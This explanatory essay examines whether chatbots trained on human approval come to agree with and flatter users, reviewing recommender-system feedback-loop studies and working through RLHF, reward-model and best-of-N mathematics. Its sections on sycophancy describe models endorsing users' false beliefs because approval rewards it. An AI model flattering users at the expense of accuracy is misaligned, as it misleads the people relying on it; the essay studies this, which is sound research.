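# Do Reward Models Trained on Human Approval Amplify Users' Preferences?

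## How human approval becomes a training signal

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human approval. Paid raters pick the better of two answers, users click a thumbs-up, and many people keep chatting. Each of these actions leaves an approval signal, a record that somebody liked an answer. A developer can use many such records to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score higher.

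People often like answers that agree with them, so a chatbot trained on approval may come to agree more. Users may then hold their views more firmly and approve of agreement even more. Researchers have studied such feedback loops for years in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos and posts people see. Whether chatbots also create these loops depends a good deal on who gives the approval and how developers use it to train the model.

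### From a click to the next version

Suppose a ChatGPT user describes a plan to leave a steady job and open a café, and asks for feedback. The user reads in the reply that the plan is brave and well prepared, and clicks the thumbs-up.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a piece of feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also stores the whole conversation, for up to five years, and according to its *Is my data used for training*, it removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Feedback without an ID can teach a model what people in this sort of conversation tend to like, but it reveals little about the individual user's preferences beyond what the conversation shows. A recommender that keeps a profile of every viewer has much more information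 about each person's preferences.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, fine-tune it on good example answers, and then use several reward signals to rate new answers it writes. Each update makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely. For a version of GPT-4o that it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, OpenAI based one of those signals on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, the company also gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage patterns. User approval can therefore affect both how a model is trained and whether it is released. Once the new version is released, users rate its answers too.

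OpenAI does not explain there how a click becomes a score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers did this for the Meta AI assistant, where users can attach a heart emoji to an answer. The researchers took a million answers from live traffic and marked each one 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, given the answer and up to ten turns of conversation before it. That prediction became one of three rewards; the other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from paid annotators' judgements. A zero means only that the user did not tap the heart, so a user who read a good answer and closed the app counts the same as one who disliked it.

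### The pipeline, stage by stage

To build a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a deadline in an internet gambling law.

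In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers, and it learns to reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the standard recipe, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

People then compare answers. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a few minutes of work yields a lot of data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how precisely any single score can represent "human preference".

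The reward model turns those pairs into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. To connect the numbers to the raters' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, this becomes

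$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training then adjusts the scores so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs.

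This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so no point on the scale marks an answer as accurate or good enough. Even a slight preference among raters produces a gap in scores. If they choose the answer that sides with the user in 55 of every 100 otherwise matched pairs, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2, in favour of siding with the user. The gap is the same whether those 55 choices reflected good judgement or flattery.

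In the last stage developers optimise the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers. (The base policy is that model as it stood before this stage.) The policy answers a stock of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards whatever scored well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough optimisation pressure drifts towards answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

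$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The penalty limits the size of the change but doesn't correct its direction, so if the reward model favours agreement, raising $\beta$ reduces the extra agreement without eliminating it.

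Two methods shorten this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N selection samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A developer can show that answer to the user without changing the policy, or train the policy on it, as Han and colleagues did with N set to 4. If one in five of the base policy's answers agrees with the user, and the reward model always scores agreement highest, picking the best of four raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 59%.

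The 2022 recipe is now only one part of training. According to Lambert, leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and a growing share of the computation goes to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Human approval plays no role in that training. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of a current chatbot's manner comes from approval, since the developers of the most complex models have not published their full recipes.

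### Whose approval, and of what

A contractor's ranking and a user's return visit both count as approval signals, but they carry quite different information.

| Signal | Who gives it | What it compares | When and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of answers | Paid raters | Several answers to someone else's prompt | Before release, for every prompt in the batch |
| Side-by-side choice | Users | Two answers to their own prompt | At once, when the product offers a choice |
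| Thumbs up or down | Users | Nothing; it judges one answer | During the chat, when users bother |
| Heart reaction | Users | Nothing; it judges one answer | During the chat, on about 0.1% of messages at Meta |
| Coming back later | Users, through behaviour | No particular answer | Days or weeks later, for every user |

Paid raters follow instructions and have no personal stake in the conversations they rate, which prevents some errors but introduces others. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted. They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that labelling many examples in a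 row can shift a person's preferences, although the training treats each label as independent.

Users judge answers to questions they care about, which makes their approval more authentic but also more biased. Few users react, and those who do are not a representative sample. Meta's heart reactions clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly. A reward model trained on these reactions therefore learns mostly from exchanges of this kind.

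Delayed signals, such as whether a user returns, have their own problems. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week; for thumbs-up the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and a contented user may well do both. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of this link, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. A return visit doesn't reveal which answer brought the person back. Lambert and colleagues have a similar concern about time on a page, closed tabs and repeated questions, which developers can collect as stand-ins for preference without asking how the product itself influences them. For example, a user may repeat a question out of fascination or because the first answer was useless.

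### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A chatbot that praises a user's plan for a café is not sycophantic if the plan is good. A rising rate of agreement is therefore not enough to establish sycophancy. Researchers also need a standard for what the answer should have been, which is far easier to find in arithmetic than in career advice.

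Developers define sycophancy somewhat differently, so two studies that report it can have measured different things. OpenAI includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery. In a 2026 study that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

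### Offline, batched and online training

Approval can also feed back into a model at very different speeds. Offline training uses a fixed set of feedback collected beforehand. For example, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained dialogue bots on rewards computed from conversations, including laughter and positive sentiment in the users' messages. The finished bot's effects on its users don't change that dataset.

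In batched retraining, a company releases a model, gathers user reactions for a while, then trains and releases a successor. Between releases, the model's parameters stay fixed regardless of how users react, which interrupts the feedback loop. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year. Computing time need not determine how often companies update their models, since one round of Meta's reinforcement learning took one to two days on 256 processors.

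Online training continually updates a system on reactions to its latest outputs. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple mathematical example in which a video recommender revises its estimate of a viewer's interests after each viewing. The viewer's attention also changes. It halves at every step, and the quality of the latest video adds to it, so each recommendation affects how long the person will watch the next one.

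The word "online" causes some confusion here, because machine-learning papers also use it for reinforcement learning in which the policy writes new answers during training. If a frozen reward model scores those answers, no person has reacted to them. The policy is then optimized against a fixed record of past approval, so the training is offline as far as users are concerned.

### Four separate claims

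The idea that approval-trained chatbots amplify preferences bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Training on approval makes a chatbot agree with users more often than it did before. This is behavioural amplification: a trait that approval favours becomes more common in the answers.
2. Users' own preferences then grow stronger, because the chatbot serves them and learns from the reaction. This is preference amplification.
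3. The effect spreads across topics, so that a chatbot rewarded for praising people's poems also goes along with their medical theories, where nobody rewarded it.
4. Offline training and batched retraining weaken the effect, or change its form, compared with online training.

Behavioural amplification does not imply preference amplification. Dean and colleagues write one equation for how the system changes in response to users and another for how each user changes in response to the system. An experiment that trains a chatbot and counts its agreeable answers provides evidence only about the first. The would-be café owner might enjoy the praise and remain as unsure as before. Conversely, a chatbot that never learns from anyone's clicks could still persuade a person to be more confident, without any feedback loop.

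Testing whether agreeableness spreads across topics requires measuring it on topics left out of training. If a developer collects approval on every topic and the chatbot then becomes more agreeable on all of them, the agreeableness may not have spread from one topic to another. Testing the claim about timing requires a comparison that changes only the schedule and keeps the approval signal the same. An offline experiment that finds more agreement shows that behavioural amplification can happen without a live loop, but it doesn't measure how much more a live loop would add.

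## What is documented about recommender systems

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of preference amplification and reports a test on Facebook's video recommendations. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that the growth in preferences comes from an assumption the researchers made about people.

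### A model in which preferences keep growing

The system describes each item by a list of numbers $x$, its features, which for a film might represent genre and length. A second list, $u$, describes how much the user values each feature. The item's score, $s_x = u^\top x$, is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The system keeps revising $u$ but leaves $x$ fixed.

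The score does two jobs. It predicts the chance that the user will like the item, $\sigma(s_x)$, through the same logistic function that turns reward gaps into choices in a reward model. It also determines how often the system shows the item, through a formula called the softmax:

$$f(x) = \frac{e^{\beta s_x}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta s_{x'}}}$$

With a large $\beta$ the system shows little except the top-scoring items. With a small one it spreads its recommendations widely.

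The user then reacts, and this is where the assumption comes in. The model sets the user's true chance of liking an item, $\pi(x)$, equal to the system's prediction plus a drift:

$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s_x) + \gamma\,\alpha_x\, r(s_x), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\, s\, e^{-s^2}$$

The user's sensitivity to recommendations is $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha_x$ is $1-\sigma(s_x)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s_x)$ for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift always has the same sign as the score, so people like the items they lean towards a little more than the system predicts, and the items they lean away from a little less. The function $r$ peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then declines, on the assumption that people with firm opinions can't shift much further.

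Last, the system compares the reaction with its prediction and adjusts $u$ by gradient descent, a standard method for reducing prediction errors in small steps. On average the adjustment is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta \sum_x f(x)\,\big[\pi(x) - \sigma(s_x)\big]\, x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The system here only corrects its predictions. It has no plan to change anybody, unlike the systems in other models that can gain by shifting users' preferences.

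The smallest possible case has two videos, one arguing for a proposal ($x=+1$) and one against it ($x=-1$), and a user whose value $u$ is 0.5. Let the sensitivity be 0.5 and the learning rate 1. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the system predicts that the user has a 62% chance of liking the first video and a 38% chance of liking the second. The drift adds 17 points to the first and subtracts 17 from the second, which makes the true chances 79% and 21%. The user therefore likes the first video more often than predicted and the second less often, so showing either one raises $u$ by 0.17 on average, to about 0.67. The predicted chance of liking the first video then rises from 62% to 66%, and with $\beta=1$, its share of recommendations rises from 73% to 79%.

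The formula recalculates the user's true liking from the new score, which raises it from 79% to 83%. Because the preference keeps rising in this way, the prediction never catches up with it. The steps do get smaller, and once the user's value has reached 2, the same formulas give an increase of only about 0.005.

If the sensitivity is zero, the user's true liking equals the prediction, so the average update is zero and the value stays at 0.5. All the amplification in the model therefore comes from the drift. Nobody estimated that drift from the behaviour of real people. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) call it their "main assumption" in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences*, a summary for Facebook's research site.

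The general proof follows the same logic for any number of items and features. Substituting the drift into the update gives

$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_x c_x\, x x^\top\Big)\, u_t$$

with every $c_x$ positive, because drift and score share a sign. As long as the items differ along every feature dimension, the matrix in brackets stretches any non-zero vector, so the user's vector grows longer at every step, whatever the learning rates. The only resting point is $u=0$, a user with no leanings at all, and the slightest leaning starts the growth. This is a sound piece of mathematics about people who never get bored and never hear from anyone outside the platform. It also leaves the speed of the growth open, which matters a good deal if one wants to know whether a real person would notice it within a year.

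### Rare items, bridges and shared features

Kalimeris and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 invented items and on real ratings of films and songs. The ratings supplied only the starting values, after which simulated users reacted according to the drift formula. These runs therefore show what the drift assumption implies for realistic catalogues, but add no evidence for it. The predicted probability that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations became concentrated on items close to the user's initial taste. When the researchers replaced average reactions with random individual ones, preferences still polarised, but recommendations narrowed much less regularly, and the narrowing depended heavily on the user's starting preferences.

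One set of simulations used rare items to represent problematic videos. These items made up between 0.1% and 1% of the stock and had high values on every feature. At every level of rarity tested, the system first recommended common items that suited the user and then moved to the rare ones. The researchers call the common items a "bridge" and suggest that borderline videos on a real platform could lead users to worse ones. However, the simulated user valued every feature positively from the start, so the rare items were always the best match, and the system was finding an existing taste at least as much as creating one.

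The researchers slowed the updates by either reducing the learning rate every 20 steps or reducing it most for the features on which the user already had large values. In both cases, the user's vector grew more slowly and recommendations stayed more varied. Since the proof covers any learning rate, slower updates delay the growth but don't reverse it.

A user's reaction to one item changes the scores of other items in proportion to how much their features overlap. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for cycling and the second for danger, and a new user starts at $(0,0)$. The system gives a mountain-biking video, $(1,1)$, a 50% chance of being liked, and the user likes it. At a learning rate of 1, the user's vector moves to $(0.5, 0.5)$. A motor-racing video, $(0,1)$, now has a score of 0.5, and its predicted chance rises from 50% to 62%, although the user has never watched one.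 A cookery video, $(0,0)$, stays at 50%.

In the model, the user's true preferences change along with the system's scores. At the sensitivity used earlier, the true chance of liking motor racing rises from 50% to 79% without the user being shown any. This follows from the model's assumption that true preferences are tied to the scores, though it may also describe some people fairly. The paper states that if the features are uncorrelated, every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves away from zero, but the proof covers only a catalogue with exactly as many items as features. With more items, videos can overlap in such a way that frequently recommending one moves another, nearly neutral one from slightly liked to slightly disliked.

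### Facebook's test

Kalimeris and colleagues also describe an experiment on real users. Facebook's researchers selected people for whom borderline nudity, which the platform permits, made up more than 25% of the video recommendations they saw, on average over a week. The system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left recommendations unchanged for about 37,000 others. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less borderline content than the other group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

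The fall in exposure was expected, since the researchers had cut the scores by nine tenths. Interactions rose slightly. If the loop had kept strengthening these people's taste for borderline videos, we would expect them to interact less once the videos became scarce. The rise fits a system that had overestimated their interest, but it could also fit people who watch such videos without liking or commenting on them. The researchers measured only exposure and engagement, which can't show whether anyone's preferences had strengthened or weakened.

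People's choices can also narrow while their tastes stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users over 1,000 rounds, holding each user's general preferences fixed. They retrained the recommenders on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced. Users' choices grew more alike without benefiting them more, and the users who did worst tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's. Popular items benefit from a similar loop. The system shows them more often, and because people can only react to what they see, the resulting records make those items look even more popular.

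In these simulations users become more alike, whereas in Kalimeris's model each user's own preferences grow stronger. Either process would appear in a platform's logs as a shrinking range of content, so logs alone are poor evidence of preference amplification.

### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

The evidence on exposure is much better. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the platform's engagement-based ranking, which is based on predictions of what the user will click on, reply to or spend time on, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

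The engagement ranking picked tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological list, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). Its political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. People felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading its selections. When asked whether they wanted more tweets like these, they rated the engagement ranking's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological list.

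A platform could ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers, which would be much closer to a chatbot's thumbs-up than to a count of clicks. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before. Deliberate approval therefore favoured agreement, even where it reduced anger. The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement ranking had chosen half of it. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would gladly read. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that explicit approval is a safe replacement for engagement.

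Personalisation and engagement may also reinforce each other. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that tested the two together and found more polarised audiences and more consumption of ideologically extreme content.

Automated audits of YouTube, in which a program clicks on whatever the site recommends, found that the clicks led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos by other routes, such as links from other websites. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) use a simulation to examine how an algorithm can favour extreme content without driving people to consume it. The simulated users get different amounts of value from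 different videos. A program that clicks blindly ends up among niche videos. Most simulated users get little value from those and choose others when they can, and the recommender, which learns from their choices, then shows the niche videos less.

Learning from reactions can therefore also limit amplification. In Kalimeris's model every leaning grows because people respond to it more warmly than expected, while here an item is removed when users respond coolly. This depends on users preferring to watch something else, and the simulation gives no reason to expect the same effect for the few who do value extreme videos. It is also only a simulation, and the evidence from YouTube itself is mixed. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on a later study co-written by Horta Ribeiro, who said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably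 consume less radical content than they typically do. However, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) mentions an audit that used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos.

### Whether exposure changes people

Liu's team then tested whether what people watch changes what they think. They built a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant started with one video and chose each subsequent one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Some received slanted recommendations, mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their views on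 the policy, their trust in the media or their feelings about the other party.

The published version, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), covers four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants and reaches the same result. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result casts doubt on stories of rapid radicalisation, but the exposure was far too short to rule out a drift in views that builds up over months or occurs only in unusually susceptible people.

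Longer experiments on real platforms at first had similar results. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two of these trials. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts, but neither made people's attitudes less polarised. Another trial restored the chronological feed and also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

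One reason not to read too much into these null results is spillover, which *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises against experiments of this type. A randomised trial assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, but people on a social network read and answer each other's posts. If a ranking algorithm also changes what people choose to post, as Milli and colleagues note, then people in both the treated and control groups see those posts.

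The other reason is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm on and off among 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) over seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The researchers moved a random half of the people who had been using the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. Those who were moved became more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25.2%, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). They also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favorably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it changed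 none of these attitudes.

The researchers found a plausible reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. According to the University of St.Gallen, they continued to follow them after the algorithm was turned off, so they kept seeing the posts. This is the best evidence so far that a feed can have a lasting influence on what people see and think. On average, though, the feed pulled people towards the content it promoted, whatever they had preferred before, so this isn't quite evidence of preference amplification. The effect on views of the Trump investigations seemed concentrated among his more loyal supporters, which looks more like an existing preference growing stronger. But party identification and affective polarization (hostility towards the other party) did not change.

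Two further experiments did change affective polarization by altering the kind of content in the feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale when the extension pushed down posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and cooled by 2.5 degrees when it added such posts. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the added posts, but the researchers found no significant change in these emotions in the survey after the experiment.

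*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 9,386 desktop users in a control group or one of five alternative rankings. An extension altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, and reduced an index of affective polarization by only 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose slightly on X, so a more engaging feed is not always more divisive.

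These effects are small, but they came from modest changes to feeds that people had used for years. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, since their extension could not change feeds on phones or affect what other people post. The experiments show that hostile or friendly content can shift people's feelings a little. Neither experiment varied how the system learns from each user, so they don't show that recommendations based on a person's own reactions strengthen that person's existing preferences.

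### How much of the premise holds

The evidence supports the premise as a claim about exposure. Ranking by engagement shows people much more of some kinds of content than they would see by following accounts, and changing the ranking reliably changes what they consume. The exceptions on YouTube involve content that most users don't want, and we should expect a system that learns from reactions to stop recommending it.

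The evidence that recommender systems change lasting preferences is much weaker than talk of filter bubbles suggests. The trials on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. Later experiments found small changes of between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees in feelings about the parties, and of 0.12 standard deviations in the views of X users who switched to the algorithmic feed. In the one clear case where an effect persisted, it did so through the accounts people had followed. None of these experiments tracked the whole loop, in which a system recommends content that suits a user's taste, learns from the reaction and strengthens the taste. In Kalimeris's model, such a loop continues if people's preferences drift as the model assumes, but the size of that drift in real people is unknown.

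There is almost no evidence on whether recommenders' effects on users spread to unrelated topics. Liu's participants watched videos on a single policy and barely changed their general feelings about the other party. The X users shifted on several issues at once, but the algorithm promoted conservative content generally, so they may have seen posts about each issue. Recommenders do use shared features to extend predictions from one item to another, and this kind of spread could be even greater in a chatbot's answers because it uses the same parameters for every subject.

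## Mathematical models of how a learned reward amplifies agreement

In Kalimeris's model of recommender systems, preferences grow stronger because people drift towards what the system recommends. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) do not model changes in users. They ask when training on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a chatbot agree with people more often than before. The answer depends on how the reward model scores agreement, how often the chatbot already agreed before this training, and how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

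They measure sycophancy as the rate at which a chatbot endorses a false belief the user has expressed. The user may state the belief outright or only imply it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change. Mistakes the chatbot would make without any hint of the user's opinion don't count.

### Reweighting the base policy

The usual training objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, has an exact solution. Let $k = 1/\beta$ be the optimisation pressure, so that a small penalty means high pressure. The best possible policy is then

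$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{k r}$ over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the pressure itself, which reverses the more common convention.)

Kalimeris's recommender also turned scores into exponential weights, but it treated all items alike before applying the scores, whereas a chatbot starts out far more likely to give some answers than others.

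Now take any trait $g$ that an answer can have, such as agreeing with the user or containing a list. Its average level changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{k r}\right)}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the base policy's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it tend to carry larger weights. Raters need not have wanted it. If they like warm answers, and the base policy's warm answers also happen to agree with the user more often, agreement will grow along with warmth.

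Agreement is easiest to follow if every answer either agrees with the user's false belief or corrects it. Let $p$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights $e^{kr}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. After training, the share that agrees is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

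Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers agree, and that each of them scores exactly 1 point more than any correcting answer. The reward tilt, which is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, is therefore 1. At pressure 1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, from 0.43 to 1.16. That is a 54% chance of agreeing. The same formula gives these results for other starting points and pressures, still with a tilt of 1:

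| Agreement before training | After, at pressure 1 | At pressure 2 | At pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

A base policy that agrees only 1% of the time barely changes at pressure 1. Reweighting only changes the probabilities of answers the policy already gives, and the size of the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when $p$ is close to 0. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly vanishes when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. That seems right when pressure is low, but enough pressure raises even a 1% agreement rate to 60%, as the last column of the table shows.

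When all the scores within each group are equal, tilt and pressure affect agreement only through their product. A 55-to-45 split among raters gives a tilt of 0.2, which raises agreement from 30% to 34% at pressure 1. At pressure 5, the product is about 1 and agreement again reaches 54%, so a slight preference among raters can have a large effect if the developer optimises hard.

### Averages and extremes

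Real scores vary within each group, so the strength of the pressure can affect whether agreement grows or shrinks, as well as by how much. At low pressure, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, so the direction depends on the average scores. Agreement grows if the reward tilt is positive and shrinks if it is negative, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. At high pressure, the exponential gives far more weight to the few best-scoring answers, and agreement can move in the opposite direction from the one the averages suggest.

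They prove this with a small counterexample, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 correcting answers score 0 and the remaining one is so clear that it scores 3. The tilt is strongly positive, at 0.97. Agreement starts at 30% and rises to 49% at pressure 1, but falls to 39% at pressure 2 and below 10% at pressure 3, where the rare excellent correction outweighs all the other answers. The reverse can also happen. A reward model that usually favours corrections may give a very high score to an occasional piece of flattery, and strong optimisation will then favour that answer.

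Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be an answer's rank among the base policy's answers, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the answer's probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = N \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

With N set to 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely, and a middle-ranked answer becomes half as likely. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 helps an answer as much as a lead of 10. The multiplier can never exceed N, so best-of-N can't shift a confident base policy as far as the exponential formula allows. If 1% of answers agree with the user and the reward model ranks all of them on top, best-of-4 raises agreement to just under 4%, and best-of-32 raises it to about 28%. This formula describes the sampling exactly,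 apart from ties in the scores, while the exponential formula describes an ideal that actual training only approaches.

### Where the tilt comes from

Optimisation can only magnify a bias towards agreement that the reward already has. If a program checks the answers, as in mathematics, such a bias means that somebody specified the check badly. If the reward is based on human choices, the bias comes from the people who made them.

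Only some of their choices matter for this. Two agreeing answers may differ in clarity or length, and a rater's choice between them carries no information about whether agreement beats correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and then average over all such pairs:

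$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the reward tilt for that prompt equals $B$.

Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs even when $B$ is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but $B$ is about −0.09 because Bradley-Terry assigns a very low score to an answer that loses so often. An audit of a preference dataset for sycophancy therefore needs to measure how decisively each kind of answer wins as well as how often.

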